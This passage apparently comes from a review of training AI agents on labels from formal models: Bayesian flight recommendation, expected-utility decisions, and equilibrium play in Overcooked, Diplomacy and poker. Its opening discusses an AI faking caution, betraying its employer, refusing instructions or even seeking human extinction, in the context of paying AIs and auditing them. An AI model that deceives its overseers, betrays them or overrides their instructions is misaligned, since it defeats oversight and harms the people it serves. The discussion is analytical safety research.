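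Fast learning is good evidence that behaviour can change early, but weaker evidence that goals can. A model like GPT-4o has already been trained on a great deal of text about how developers train AIs, so 32 examples at that stage don't show that caution came before understanding. Tests with larger prizes are also limited, since an AI that fakes caution at $1,000 can fake it at $100,000. Zhang and colleagues' questions about astronomical prizes measure only a model's stated choices, which may differ from what it would do with a real opportunity.

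Critics also argue that a risk-averse AI would be less useful. Running a company, negotiating a treaty and pursuing an uncertain research idea all require taking risks. Thornley and MacAskill answer that the AI should be cautious only about its own pay, and that its employer can design the pay to encourage risk-taking where it is wanted. Hedge funds do this with traders who are cautious about their own savings. Thornley and MacAskill add that a falling marginal utility of money doesn't imply falling effort, because utility differences describe choices between gambles, not how hard an agent works.

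When research is difficult to evaluate, an employer can reward only the quality it can detect. Delaying payment and auditing randomly chosen work reduce this problem, and they work better on a risk-averse AI because it is more likely to prefer a small bonus to a risky betrayal. Both methods still require someone to recognise good work eventually.

Thornley and MacAskill accept that CARA would be the wrong goal for an AI that cared only about human welfare. Such an AI, applying CARA to welfare, might refuse any instruction that slightly raised the chance of a catastrophe, however large the benefit. They say it might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out worse fates. Paying the AI helps if it expects to be able to use the money to soften a catastrophe. If it thinks it has a probability p of doing so, it tolerates instructions that multiply the risk of catastrophe by up to 1/(1 − p),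 or 10 when p is 90%. But if the original risk is tiny, a harmless instruction could multiply it by 1,000, and the AI would then need to be 99.9% sure it could soften the catastrophe. They therefore advise companies to combine CARA with following instructions within rules, not with unconstrained welfare maximisation.

The hedge fund answer also depends on the AI keeping its own money separate from everyone else's. The spread of risk aversion to users' money suggests that small models don't do this reliably. A developer could test whether a model does by training one version only on gambles with the AI's own money and another on the same gambles plus examples about clients, then comparing each version's advice with the choice that maximizes the client's expected utility.

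## Experiments with labels from probability and expected-utility models

A developer needs a client's utility function to label gambles made with the client's money, but an agent often has to infer what someone wants from a few of their choices. Developers can use probability theory to compute labels for that inference as well as for the decision that follows from it.

### Inferring a traveller's preferences

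In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025), a language model recommends flights to a simulated traveller. In each of five rounds, the model sees three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, recommends one, and then learns which one the traveller chose. Every traveller gives each feature a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 and chooses the flight with the highest weighted sum. This gives 5⁴ = 625 possible travellers, or 624 without the one who gives every feature a weight of 0.

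The labels come from a program called the Bayesian Assistant. It starts with a prior, which is the probability of each traveller before any evidence and is the same for all 624. After each choice, it applies Bayes' rule by multiplying each traveller's probability by the likelihood, the chance that this traveller would have made that choice, and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Since the travellers never make mistakes, the program uses a likelihood of 1 or 0. It then averages the travellers' weights according to the new probabilities and recommends the flight that scores highest under the average.

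Suppose there are only two possible travellers. The thrifty one has a weight of −1 on price and ignores everything else. The hurried one has weights of −1 on duration and −0.5 on price. The table shows how three flights score, with price and duration on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Flight | Price | Duration | Thrifty score | Hurried score | Score under average weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.10 | −0.85 | −0.475 |
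| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.30 | −0.35 | −0.325 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.90 | −0.55 | −0.725 |

Before the first choice, each traveller has a probability of 0.5, so the average weights are −0.75 for price and −0.5 for duration, and the program recommends flight B. If the traveller then takes flight A, the probability that they are the thrifty one becomes

(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1.

After the first wrong recommendation, all later ones will be right. But with 624 candidates, a choice usually eliminates only some of them. On new sets of flights, the Bayesian Assistant picks the traveller's favourite 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Random guessing would get 33%. Qiu and colleagues also had people play the assistant for a sample of the travellers, and these people picked the favourite 47% of the time after five rounds.

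### Why wrong guesses can teach more than right answers

Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned three open models with seven to nine billion parameters on 6,240 of these five-round conversations. In one version the target answers were the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, and in the other they were the flights the traveller chose. The table shows how often each fine-tuned model picked the traveller's favourite flight after five rounds.

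| | Untrained | Trained on true choices | Trained on the Assistant's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 37% | 53% | 68% |

The models trained only on correct answers were less accurate than those trained on the Assistant's guesses. The correct answers often depend on information that the model can't have yet. In the two-traveller example, a file of true choices pairs the same opening prompt with two different targets, A for the thrifty traveller and B for the hurried one. No rule that uses only the prompt can produce both. A file of the Assistant's guesses has B both times. Its labels depend only on evidence that the model can also see, so they show how a recommendation should change as that evidence comes in. In *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, a post about the same experiment, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) explain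 that they expected the guesses to teach a model to maintain uncertainty.

In principle, training on the true choices should be enough. With unlimited examples, the best fit to them is the true probability of each choice given the evidence, and no method can beat picking the most probable flight. With the Assistant's labels, the model seems not to need to average over many travellers. But Qiu and colleagues saw no significant improvement when they fine-tuned on more examples, so a shortage of data may not be the whole explanation.

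They did rule out one simpler explanation, that a few wrong labels help only by stopping a model from memorising its training data. They replaced 40% of the true choices with a random wrong flight, roughly the Assistant's own error rate. Gemma's accuracy after five rounds fell to 45%, barely above that of the untrained model. The Assistant's errors help because they are the best guesses from the information available at the time.

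### Beliefs inside the trained model

Lu and colleagues' agents changed how they played but did not adopt the beliefs about other people in their labels. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues examined whether labels from the Bayesian Assistant had a deeper effect. They compared the fine-tuned Gemma models' recommendations with the Assistant's instead of with the traveller's choices. The Bayes-trained model, which was trained on the Assistant's guesses, agreed with the Assistant 84% of the time. The answer-trained model, which was trained on true choices, agreed 69% of the time. When the Bayes-trained model disagreed, it gave an average probability of 52% to the Assistant's second choice and 17% to the Assistant's last choice. For the answer-trained model, the figures were 48% and 26%, so its disagreements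 followed the Assistant's ranking less closely.

The researchers then used linear probes, which are simple formulas fitted to estimate a quantity from a network's internal activations. From about the 15th of the network's 42 layers, the probes could recover the Assistant's probabilities for the traveller's weights. The probes were more accurate in the Bayes-trained model than in the answer-trained one, and could hardly recover the probabilities at all in the untrained one.

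A network can contain a belief that has no effect on its answers, so Tsvilodub and colleagues also replaced the beliefs. They averaged the activations typical of, for example, a strong preference for cheap flights, and blended the average into eight layers as the model ran. They then checked whether the recommendation matched what the Assistant would say with the new belief, giving equal weight to cases where it should change and cases where it should not. The Bayes-trained model scored 77%, while the answer-trained model scored 52%, which is close to chance.

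Two further tests separate the models' beliefs from how those beliefs affect their choices. In the first, inserting the Bayes-trained model's beliefs into the answer-trained model raised its score from 52% to 61%, still well short of 77%. In the second, the researchers fed the beliefs found by the probes into the explicit expected-utility formula. The formula agreed with the Assistant more often than either model did, by 2 percentage points over the Bayes-trained model and 9 over the answer-trained model. The answer-trained model therefore contained useful information about the traveller that it wasn't using. Tsvilodub and colleagues still conclude that the Bayes-trained model is not a genuine Bayesian decision maker, because its beliefs are inexact and only partly control its choices.

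If computed labels can give a model beliefs that it acts on, labels from a wrong formal model can presumably give it wrong beliefs. Neither experiment described so far tests this, because the formal model is correct by construction. The simulated travellers have fixed weights, never make mistakes, and come in 624 equally common types, as the Bayesian Assistant assumes. There is therefore almost no model error, as distinguished earlier from learning error.

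### Wrong assumptions about the traveller

Qiu and colleagues tested one wrong assumption by changing the Assistant's prior before it produced the labels. One set of labels used the correct prior. Another used untrained Gemma's guesses about travellers, which put most probability on "no preference" for every feature except the number of stops. A third used the opposite of those guesses. The table shows how often Gemma picked the traveller's favourite after training on each set.

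| Prior behind the labels | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (all travellers equally likely) | 57% | 76% |
| Gemma's own guesses | 51% | 71% |
| The opposite of Gemma's guesses | 50% | 66% |

The wrong priors lowered accuracy after five rounds by 5 and 10 percentage points, but even the worse of the two gave higher accuracy than training on the true choices, which gave 61%. This is some of the clearest evidence that a misspecified formal model can still supply useful labels, although it comes from one small language model. Qiu and colleagues measured only accuracy, so it's unclear whether Gemma had adopted the wrong prior or had just learned to update less well.

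A wrong prior is also a milder error than a wrong likelihood. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026), a review, explains that a prior loses influence as data accumulate, whereas more data generally can't repair a wrong likelihood. The data here are the same traveller's choices, not the training labels. With the opposite prior, the harm to Gemma did not shrink between the first and fifth rounds, but five choices may be too few for the prior's influence to fade noticeably.

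The Assistant's likelihood would be wrong for many real people. Because it uses a weighted sum, it can represent someone who likes early departures or late ones, but not someone who wants to leave at about 2 p.m. Suppose such a person is shown three flights that differ only in departure time, at 6 a.m., 2 p.m. and 10 p.m., and chooses the one at 2 p.m. A traveller with a negative weight on departure time would have chosen the earliest flight and one with a positive weight the latest, so only the 5³ − 1 = 124 travellers with a weight of zero remain possible. The Assistant becomes certain that this person doesn't care when they leave, and ignores departure time in all later recommendations.

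The assumption that travellers never slip causes a similar problem. If the hurried traveller in the two-traveller example clicks on flight A by accident, their probability drops to zero and stays there, because zero times anything is zero. An assistant that allowed for a 20% chance of a slip, split evenly between the other two flights, would put the probability of the thrifty traveller at

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 89%,

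and later choices could correct it. Tsvilodub and colleagues report how much the stricter rule costs. The Assistant's accuracy falls from 81% to 68% when one of the traveller's choices is random, and to 42% when three are.

When simulated travellers chose a flight other than their favourite between 10% and 60% of the time, Gemma was more accurate than the Bayesian Assistant, which had produced its training labels. A plausible reason is that Gemma learned to shift its recommendation after each choice without completely ruling out any type of traveller. The agent did better because it had copied the formal model imperfectly, as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma with a wrong label.

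### Real people and other products

Qiu and colleagues also recruited 500 people to act as travellers. Each rated their own preferences and then chose from five sets of flights. The researchers told them to be consistent, but their choices matched their ratings only 60% of the time. Some of the mismatch was probably due to inattention, but some may come from the formula, since a five-point rating of early against late departures gives people no way to express a preference for 2 p.m.

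The Bayesian Assistant and all the trained models did much worse with these people than with simulated travellers. The Bayes-trained models still did consistently better than the answer-trained ones, and they also beat the Assistant itself. So the advantage of the Bayesian labels doesn't depend on travellers following the formula perfectly.

With real people, the Bayes-trained models beat the untrained models only in some model families. The untrained models did well from the start, though they didn't improve from round to round. Most people want cheap flights, and a language model can predict that without any evidence. When Qiu and colleagues limited the simulated travellers to preferences that real people had reported, untrained Gemma's accuracy rose from 37% to about 60%. The prior used to compute the labels treats a preference for long, expensive flights as no rarer than a preference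 for short, cheap ones. On new flights labelled by people's stated preferences, untrained Gemma was the best model before it had seen any choices, and the Bayes-trained model overtook it only later. Training on the unrealistic prior seems to have removed some of the model's existing knowledge about travellers. A developer could avoid much of this by surveying real customers first and using their preferences as the prior.

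The training also carried over to tasks for which nobody had computed labels. Gemma scored 66% on hotel recommendations after Bayesian training and 53% after training on true choices. Another task was a simulated web shop with real products described in ordinary text, where shoppers want things like a machine-washable shirt in size XL. Writing out a Bayesian model of all their possible wishes would be very difficult. The table shows accuracy in the shop after five rounds.

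| | Untrained | Flights, true choices | Flights, Assistant's guesses | Trained on shopping itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54% | 61% | 73% | 84% |
| Llama 3 | 59% | 63% | 70% | 82% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 43% | 66% | 69% | 81% |

For Qwen, the difference between the two kinds of flight training is small enough to be chance. For the other two models, learning to infer preferences about flights clearly helped with shirts and furniture. The shopping task has different products and a far larger space of preferences, but its customers are also simulated and perfectly consistent. A text-matching score determines what each shopper wants, their goals never change, and they always choose the product with the highest score.

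### Labels from a model's own probabilities

The Bayesian Assistant supplies both the beliefs and the recommendations that follow from them. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, computed only the recommendations. They wrote descriptions of cases from 20 public datasets, such as a loan application or a machine that might fail, and in each case asked a small language model five times for the probability of the relevant event. The training target was the average of the five answers, together with the action that has the highest expected utility if that average is right.

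Each case has two actions, such as helping a student who may drop out or holding off. Acting when the event wouldn't have happened incurs a false-positive cost, and holding off when it does happen incurs a false-negative cost. Acting is the better choice when the probability is at least

false-positive cost / (false-positive cost + false-negative cost).

Gans uses the same threshold rule. In one example, unnecessary support for a student costs 100 and failing to help a student who then drops out costs 1,000, so the threshold for intervening is 100/1,100, or 9.1%. If the model puts the probability of dropping out at 30%, intervening has an expected cost of 0.7 × 100 = 70 and not intervening has an expected cost of 0.3 × 1,000 = 300, so the label is "30%, intervene".

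If the true probability is only 5%, intervening has an expected loss of 95, compared with 50 for holding off, but the label is still "intervene". Yamin and colleagues accept this because they want the model's actions to follow from its beliefs. They don't try to improve the beliefs, and they never use the recorded outcomes as training targets.

The untrained models, six small versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, did not meet even this modest goal. When they answered without reasoning first, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability in the same answer. Mentioning costs in the prompt also shifted their probabilities by 0.16 to 0.24 more than random variation would explain, although the cost of helping a student doesn't indicate whether the student will drop out. Fine-tuning on short answers reduced that shift to between 0.02 and 0.12 and made decisions more consistent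 in every model.

Yamin and colleagues kept five of the 20 subjects out of training. On these subjects, five of the six models made decisions that contradicted their stated probabilities about as often as on familiar subjects (within 3 percentage points), and the sixth did slightly better. The models had more trouble with unfamiliar wordings. The researchers expressed the same choice in eight ways, including as an insurance policy, a bet and a contract. When they left a whole type of wording out of training, 16% to 43% of decisions on that type contradicted the model's stated probability, which was still better than before training.

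Training on written-out calculations brought the error below 2% for the three strongest models on familiar wordings. But on unfamiliar types, three of the six models did worse than they had before training when prompted to reason step by step. The arithmetic transfers well, but the models have more trouble matching the numbers in a new description to the right costs. A developer who trains an agent on insurance examples can't assume it will handle a bet with the same odds and payoffs.

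### Training a model to say that a cost is missing

The problems so far contained every number the formula needs. Real requests often leave some out, and a formal model that fills the gap with a default value will still produce a confident label. For such cases, Yamin and colleagues tried a different label, under which the agent should give its probability, name the missing cost and make no decision.

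Half of the problems stated both costs. The other half omitted the false-positive cost, the false-negative cost or both, in equal numbers. The researchers replaced each omitted sentence with an irrelevant one of similar length, so the model couldn't detect the omission from the length of the prompt. In the student example, they replaced the sentence about the cost of unnecessary support with "The intervention takes about 45 minutes to carry out."

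If the cost of unnecessary support isn't given, the threshold could be almost anywhere. If that cost is 10, the threshold is about 1%, and the model should help a student with a 30% chance of dropping out. If it is 9,000, the threshold is 90%, and the model should not help that student.

Before fine-tuning, models that answered directly identified which costs were missing, or that none were, in only 11% to 43% of problems. Random guessing among the four possible answers would be right 25% of the time. Step-by-step reasoning and a worked example raised the larger models' scores, but never above 87%. After fine-tuning on short answers, the smallest Gemma model scored 85%, the largest scored 99.7%, and every other model scored at least 93%. Fine-tuning on longer answers with written-out reasoning gave scores between 59% and 93%, never better than with short answers and often worse.

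After the short-answer training, 12% to 27% of the models' decisions on complete problems contradicted their own stated probability. This was better than the untrained models' direct answers, but for all except the two smallest models it was worse than asking the untrained model to reason step by step. The short target answers leave no room for the calculation, and adding the calculation to the targets usually made the decisions even worse. Yamin and colleagues infer that diagnosing a problem and solving it in the same response is too difficult for one small model.

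Their solution is to use two models. The first, a gatekeeper trained on short answers, checks whether the problem is missing a cost. If it is, the gatekeeper names the missing cost and stops. Otherwise it passes the problem to a specialist, which was trained only on complete problems and writes out its calculation. The specialist contradicted its own stated probability in 2% to 18% of the problems it received.

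Yamin and colleagues scored the whole system on whether it gave the right diagnosis and, for complete problems, the right decision. The two-model system was the most accurate option for five of the six base models, scoring 88% to 99%. A single model trained on short answers scored 78% to 94%, and was ahead by less than two points for the smallest Gemma. The two models need no further training, though running both takes more computing time. The two-model system is a practical way to stop an agent from guessing missing information, at least when the developer knows what can be missing.

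Declining isn't always the best answer. Losing a student is probably worse than spending 45 minutes on support. If the amounts are in dollars and an adviser's time costs $50, the threshold for helping is 50/1,050, or about 5%, so helping a student with a 30% risk is clearly right. The answer key treats the 45 minutes as irrelevant, so it marks this reasoning as an error. An agent trained on many such labels might ask for an exact figure when a rough estimate would do, but Yamin and colleagues did not test for this.

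### Gaps that the formula can't represent

The prompts help the agent a great deal. Each lists four possible answers: the false-positive cost is missing, the false-negative cost is missing, both are missing, or the information is sufficient. So the agent doesn't have to work out for itself what might be missing. The cost sentences are also easy to recognise. In the printed templates for all eight wordings, the false-positive sentence starts with "If the event does not occur" and the false-negative sentence with "If the event occurs". A program could diagnose every problem correctly just by searching for these two phrases. Holding out a wording from training doesn't remove this shortcut, because the held-out wording uses the same phrases.

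The training doesn't cover any considerations that the formula leaves out. In the student example, the formula assumes that support always works. Suppose support costs 100 and a dropout costs the university 1,100. Helping a student who would otherwise leave then saves a net 1,000, and the threshold is 100/1,100, or 9.1%. But if support keeps only half of those students enrolled, the threshold rises to 100/(0.5 × 1,100), or 18%. If it keeps one in 20, the expected saving is at most 0.05 × 1,100 = 55, less than the support costs, so the university shouldn't offer it even to a student who is certain to leave. Because the prompt includes both costs, the label is "enough information", and the training would treat asking whether the support works as a mistake.

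## Tests of equilibrium-trained agents with human partners and opponents

In a game, the best action depends on what the other players do. Computing a label from a Nash equilibrium means assuming that the other players play their part of the same equilibrium. People often don't, and how much this matters depends on the kind of game.

### When equilibrium play is safe

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Let v be the agent's average winnings when both players follow an equilibrium. The opponent is then already holding the agent's winnings as low as possible, so if the opponent switches to any other strategy, the agent still gets v or more. When neither side starts with an advantage, v is 0, so the agent doesn't lose on average to anyone. Its designers don't need data about people to get this guarantee.

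The guarantee only protects against losing. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to choose each move a third of the time. This strategy breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock, while always playing paper would win every round.

With three players, the guarantee fails even if the game is zero-sum. Suppose each player picks heads or tails, and anyone who chooses differently from the other two pays each of them one point. If all three choose at random, they are in equilibrium and break even on average. But if the other two both happen to always pick heads, an agent that chooses at random is alone in half of the rounds and loses an average of one point a round.

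In cooperative games, a partner's mistake hurts both players. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small games. In the competitive game, the agent expects 3 points against a perfect opponent and gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it expects 8 points with a perfect partner and gets 1, the worst possible result, when the partner errs.

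### Two conventions that don't mix

Cooperation can fail even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose an agent and a person carry ingredients around a ring-shaped kitchen. They deliver ten soups if they walk in the same direction and none if they keep colliding.

| | Person goes clockwise | Person goes anticlockwise |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goes clockwise | 10 | 0 |
| Agent goes anticlockwise | 0 | 10 |

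Both matching pairs are equilibria, and each gives the highest score possible in the game. An agent that practises only with copies of itself will probably settle on one of them. If it settles on anticlockwise and 90% of people go clockwise, it will deliver one soup on average, compared with nine if it went clockwise and five if it chose a direction at random.

The payoffs are the same in both directions, and the model omits the convention that determines which way people walk. A solver can't work out that convention from the payoffs, even with more computing power.

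### Cooking with people in Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn 20 points for every onion soup they serve. Some agents trained with copies of themselves (self-play), some with a small population of similar agents, and others with a network that imitated people. The researchers had recorded about 16 games between people for each of five kitchen layouts. They trained the imitation network on half of these games and used the other half to train a separate simulated human for testing.

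Sixty people then each played all five layouts with one type of agent. Teams with the agent trained on the human model scored higher than the others in three layouts and about as high as the best alternative in the other two. Across all layouts, its advantage was statistically significant over both the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population-trained agent (p < 0.01). In some layouts, its teams also outscored pairs of people.

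The self-play agents were trained well enough to score very highly with copies of themselves. But in the ring-shaped kitchen they usually acted as if traffic would flow in one direction, and they kept colliding with people until the person gave way. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only one and waited beside it while their human partner filled the other.

A planning program provides clearer evidence that the assumption about the partner was the problem, because the program used no learning and so weak training can't explain its results. It computed near-optimal joint plans for both cooks, but its scores still fell sharply with a simulated human, who moved much more slowly than the plans assumed.

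Using a model of human play doesn't always help, though. A planner that relied on one model of human play got stuck in loops when its partner was a slightly different model. In one starting position, the agent trained on the human model left most of the hard work to its partner. Carroll and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning that hadn't worked well.

*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives a later example, in which an agent was trained for the wrong goal. The agent spoiled a person's plan to cook tomato soup because it had practised with a pool of self-play agents that made only onion soup. Those agents never made tomato soup because it took more moves and the reward did not include the person's preferences.

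Carroll and colleagues suggested that an agent trained on many layouts might have to learn more general ways of cooperating, which could make self-play more viable. Later work has had some success with varied training. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), an agent trained with partners that followed deliberately different conventions was the only one to beat the average score for playing with an expert human, though this was in a single layout. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varies both partners and layouts, and its agent did better than five earlier methods in games with 73 people on two layouts. An agent may therefore be able to avoid a private convention without human data.

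### Diplomacy from scratch

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. All players reveal their orders at the same time. One player's unit can support another's attack, but only if the two orders match exactly. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they have to guess what their allies intend.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues at Facebook (now Meta) trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without data from human games (*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, 2021). On each turn, DORA approximates an equilibrium among a limited set of promising orders. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, it averaged 78% against top human players over 26 games, after a correction for luck.

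In the seven-player game, equally strong players average a score of one seventh, or 14.3%. DORA and SearchBot, an earlier program built from human games, both scored below that when playing alone against six copies of the other. DORA averaged 11%, and SearchBot averaged only 1.1%.

Bakhtin and colleagues also trained a second DORA, which differed only in its random seed. One version scored 7.5% when it played alone against six copies of the other, which scored 3.2% when the roles were reversed. This looks like the kitchen problem on a larger scale, with each training run producing its own conventions. An agent trained by a related method, but starting from human games, scored 36% against six SearchBots, so the starting point made a large difference.

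DORA's training also left it exploitable. An opponent trained to beat it in the two-player game won 90.5% of the time. No opponent could average more than 50% across the two sides against an equilibrium strategy, so DORA had not found one, although the top human players didn't discover how to exploit it. In the seven-player game, its method isn't guaranteed to find an equilibrium. Incomplete training could also explain some of DORA's trouble with unfamiliar players, but this is hard to separate from a clash of conventions.

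### A penalty for playing unlike people

An agent whose training starts from human games can still drift away from human conventions as it practises with itself. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced piKL, a method that penalises this drift.

They first train a network on human games to predict how likely a person is to choose each action a. Call this probability τ(a). The agent then estimates the value Q(a) of each action and looks for probabilities π(a) that maximise

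the sum of π(a) × Q(a) − λ × the sum of π(a) × log[π(a)/τ(a)].

The first sum is the agent's expected score. The second is the KL divergence between the agent's policy and the human one, which grows as the agent favours actions that people rarely take. The constant λ sets how much a departure costs. For fixed values of Q, the best policy makes π(a) proportional to

τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ).

Suppose people choose a familiar order 90% of the time and an unusual one 10% of the time, and the agent estimates the values of these orders at 0.20 and 0.22. If λ is 0.01, always choosing the unusual order gains 0.02 but incurs a penalty of 0.01 × log(1/0.1) = 0.023, which outweighs the gain. The best policy mixes the two orders in proportions that depend on λ.

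| λ | How often the agent chooses the unusual order |
|---|---|
| Very large | 10% |
| 0.1 | 12% |
| 0.01 | 45% |
| 0.001 | Almost always |

Human habit therefore has the most influence when two actions are about equally good. If the unusual order were worth 0.30, an agent with λ = 0.01 would choose it more than 99.9% of the time.

The program applies the same penalty to every player when it searches for an equilibrium, so it also predicts that the others will play somewhat like people. Jacob and colleagues found that with λ = 0.1, their Diplomacy agent predicted human orders as accurately as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ = 0.001, it scored slightly higher than a search with no penalty and still predicted human orders better. DORA's top choice matched the human order only 29% of the time.

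### Diplodocus in a human tournament

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used the penalty during self-play as well as during games. Its agent, Diplodocus, models other players with a range of λ values, some close to human habit and some more calculating, but mostly uses a very small λ for its own moves. This lets it plan for human-like play without copying human mistakes.

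They tested two versions in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that a program was present but not which player it was. The table shows each program's rank among the 43 participants, human and artificial, who played at least five games.

| Program | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 3 |
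| Best response to imitated humans | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 32 |

Each program played 50 games, and the standard errors are 3 to 4 percentage points. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is clear, but the order of the top three programs could be due to chance. The third program had only learned to beat a network that imitates people, and that alone produced most of the improvement. DORA scored close to an average player's 14.3%, so its conventions reduced it from superhuman strength to roughly average.

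Three expert players judged the programs' moves without knowing which program had made them. All three named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest program and the one they would most like to cooperate with.

In a separate test with only programs playing, an agent that started from human games but practised without the penalty scored 15%, while the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%. Developers often use a similar penalty when training language models by reinforcement learning, but it usually keeps the model close to its own earlier behaviour, which preserves human conventions only if the earlier model had learned them.

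### Language models trained on poker solvers

Two-player poker is zero-sum, so an equilibrium is a sensible source of labels, but getting a language model to learn it is difficult. In *PokerBench*, Zhuang, Gupta and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the small model Llama-3-8B on 110,000 decisions labelled by poker solvers, which are programs that approximate equilibrium play. On 11,000 test decisions, the fine-tuned model matched the solver's action and bet size 78% of the time, compared with 54% for GPT-4. But it then lost to GPT-4 by 22 big blinds per 100 hands, where a big blind is the minimum bet.

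The lead of 22 big blinds per 100 hands against GPT-4 may be luck, because the match lasted only 1,000 hands. *SpinGPT* (Maugin and Cazenave, 2025) reports a margin of error of 12.9 big blinds per 100 hands for a different match of 30,000 hands. If results varied as much from hand to hand, the margin for 1,000 hands would be about 12.9 × √30 ≈ 71. Results probably varied less against GPT-4, because the players had half as many chips, but a lead of 22 is still weak evidence.

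In 15 of 60 hands, GPT-4 bet into the player who had led the betting in the previous round, which equilibrium players rarely do, and it won all 15. The labels assume equilibrium play on both sides, so the training data contained few examples of how to respond to this bet. A complete equilibrium strategy would include a response, so the problem was the choice of training situations, not the solution concept. The labels for the first betting round also came from six-player tables, where fewer hands are worth playing than in a two-player match.

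Matching a solver more often doesn't guarantee a better result against a particular opponent. Zhuang and colleagues give an example from rock-paper-scissors in which one player always plays rock and the other plays rock and scissors equally often. The second player's strategy is closer to equilibrium, and a perfect opponent would win less from it, but against the first player it loses half the rounds and ties the rest.

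Over 50,000 hands, the most accurate version of Zhuang and colleagues' model beat two less accurate versions by 25 and 51 big blinds per 100 hands, so accuracy is informative about how well a model plays. But because accuracy is the percentage of matching answers, it counts a slightly wrong call the same as a mistake that loses every chip.

Single-action labels also lose information that poker players need. Suppose the equilibrium strategy with a certain hand is to bet 60% of the time and check (pass without betting) 40% of the time. If the label records only the most frequent action, a model can match it perfectly by always betting, and an opponent can learn this pattern. The two actions have equal value in equilibrium even though one is more frequent, and mixing them keeps the opponent from inferring the hand. Training on the action probabilities would keep this information.

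Solver labels can still improve on human ones. Maugin and Cazenave first trained a model on 320,000 decisions by Maugin, a professional player, and then on a mixture of solver labels and his decisions. The final model matched the solver's action, with some tolerance for bet size, 78% of the time. It beat the version trained only on human decisions by 13 big blinds per 100 hands, with a margin of error of 7. The final model was designed for three-player tournaments, where even a perfect equilibrium strategy could lose, and it hasn't yet played strong human opponents in them.

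*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of weak training. The researchers trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B on about 5,000 solver actions with written reasoning, then used reinforcement learning with rewards from the solver. In a simplified form of poker, the model's losses to an equilibrium program over 100 games fell from 68.5 chips to 34. When they instead trained the model to call a solver during play, it lost only 3 chips. The solver's advice was good in both cases, so most of the remaining loss was learning error. If a solver is fast enough to use during play, a developer may not need to train the model on its answers.

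Recent general-purpose models also play below equilibrium level without this training. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) has each model play 5,000 hands against a near-equilibrium program and corrects the results for luck. GPT-5.3 lost about 16 big blinds per 100 hands. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) gave GPT-5.5 rules written by human experts, and the model lost about 6 big blinds per 100 hands. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (Wang, Beardsell and colleagues, 2026) added rules derived from a solver to the prompts of several models, which raised their agreement with the solver's most frequent action from 57% to 76%.

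The opponents in all these poker matches were programs. To test whether a trained model still has the zero-sum guarantee, developers could train an opponent to exploit the model, as Bakhtin and colleagues did with DORA. A small loss to that opponent would be better evidence that the model is safe against people than a high percentage of matching answers.

### Conversation and copies

Negotiation brings back the problem of conventions, because language is itself a convention. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that an agent trained from scratch by self-play would almost certainly not end up speaking English. A language model can already write English, so a developer can leave the wording to it and compute only the strategy. Sun and colleagues describe a bargaining system in which a separate module sets the offers and the language model handles the conversation. But if the module's estimate of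 what people will accept is wrong, people will reject its offers, however politely the language model words them.

The usual equilibrium calculation can also be wrong when an agent plays a copy of itself, because Nash equilibrium assumes that one player can change its move while the other's stays the same. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, propose an alternative in which the other player makes the same change with probability b. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 90, 45, 15 and 10, an agent that switches from cooperation to defection then expects 15b + 90(1 − b) points. Mutual cooperation gives 45, so switching doesn't raise its expected score if b is at least 0.6.

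Nine models played a one-round prisoner's dilemma. Without information about the other player, all except GPT-4o defected almost every time. When told how similar the other player was to them, six of the nine went from always defecting at 0% similarity to always cooperating by a score somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Some models also responded to scores that were only random noise, so their cooperation wasn't always based on evidence.

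A similarity score between two language models doesn't predict what a person will do. An agent that cooperates with similar models because it expects them to make the same choice as it does would need separate evidence that a human partner tends to do so too. Without that evidence, the agent could cooperate and get 10 points while the person defects and gets 90.

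## Agents trained in economic and financial simulators and then used outside them

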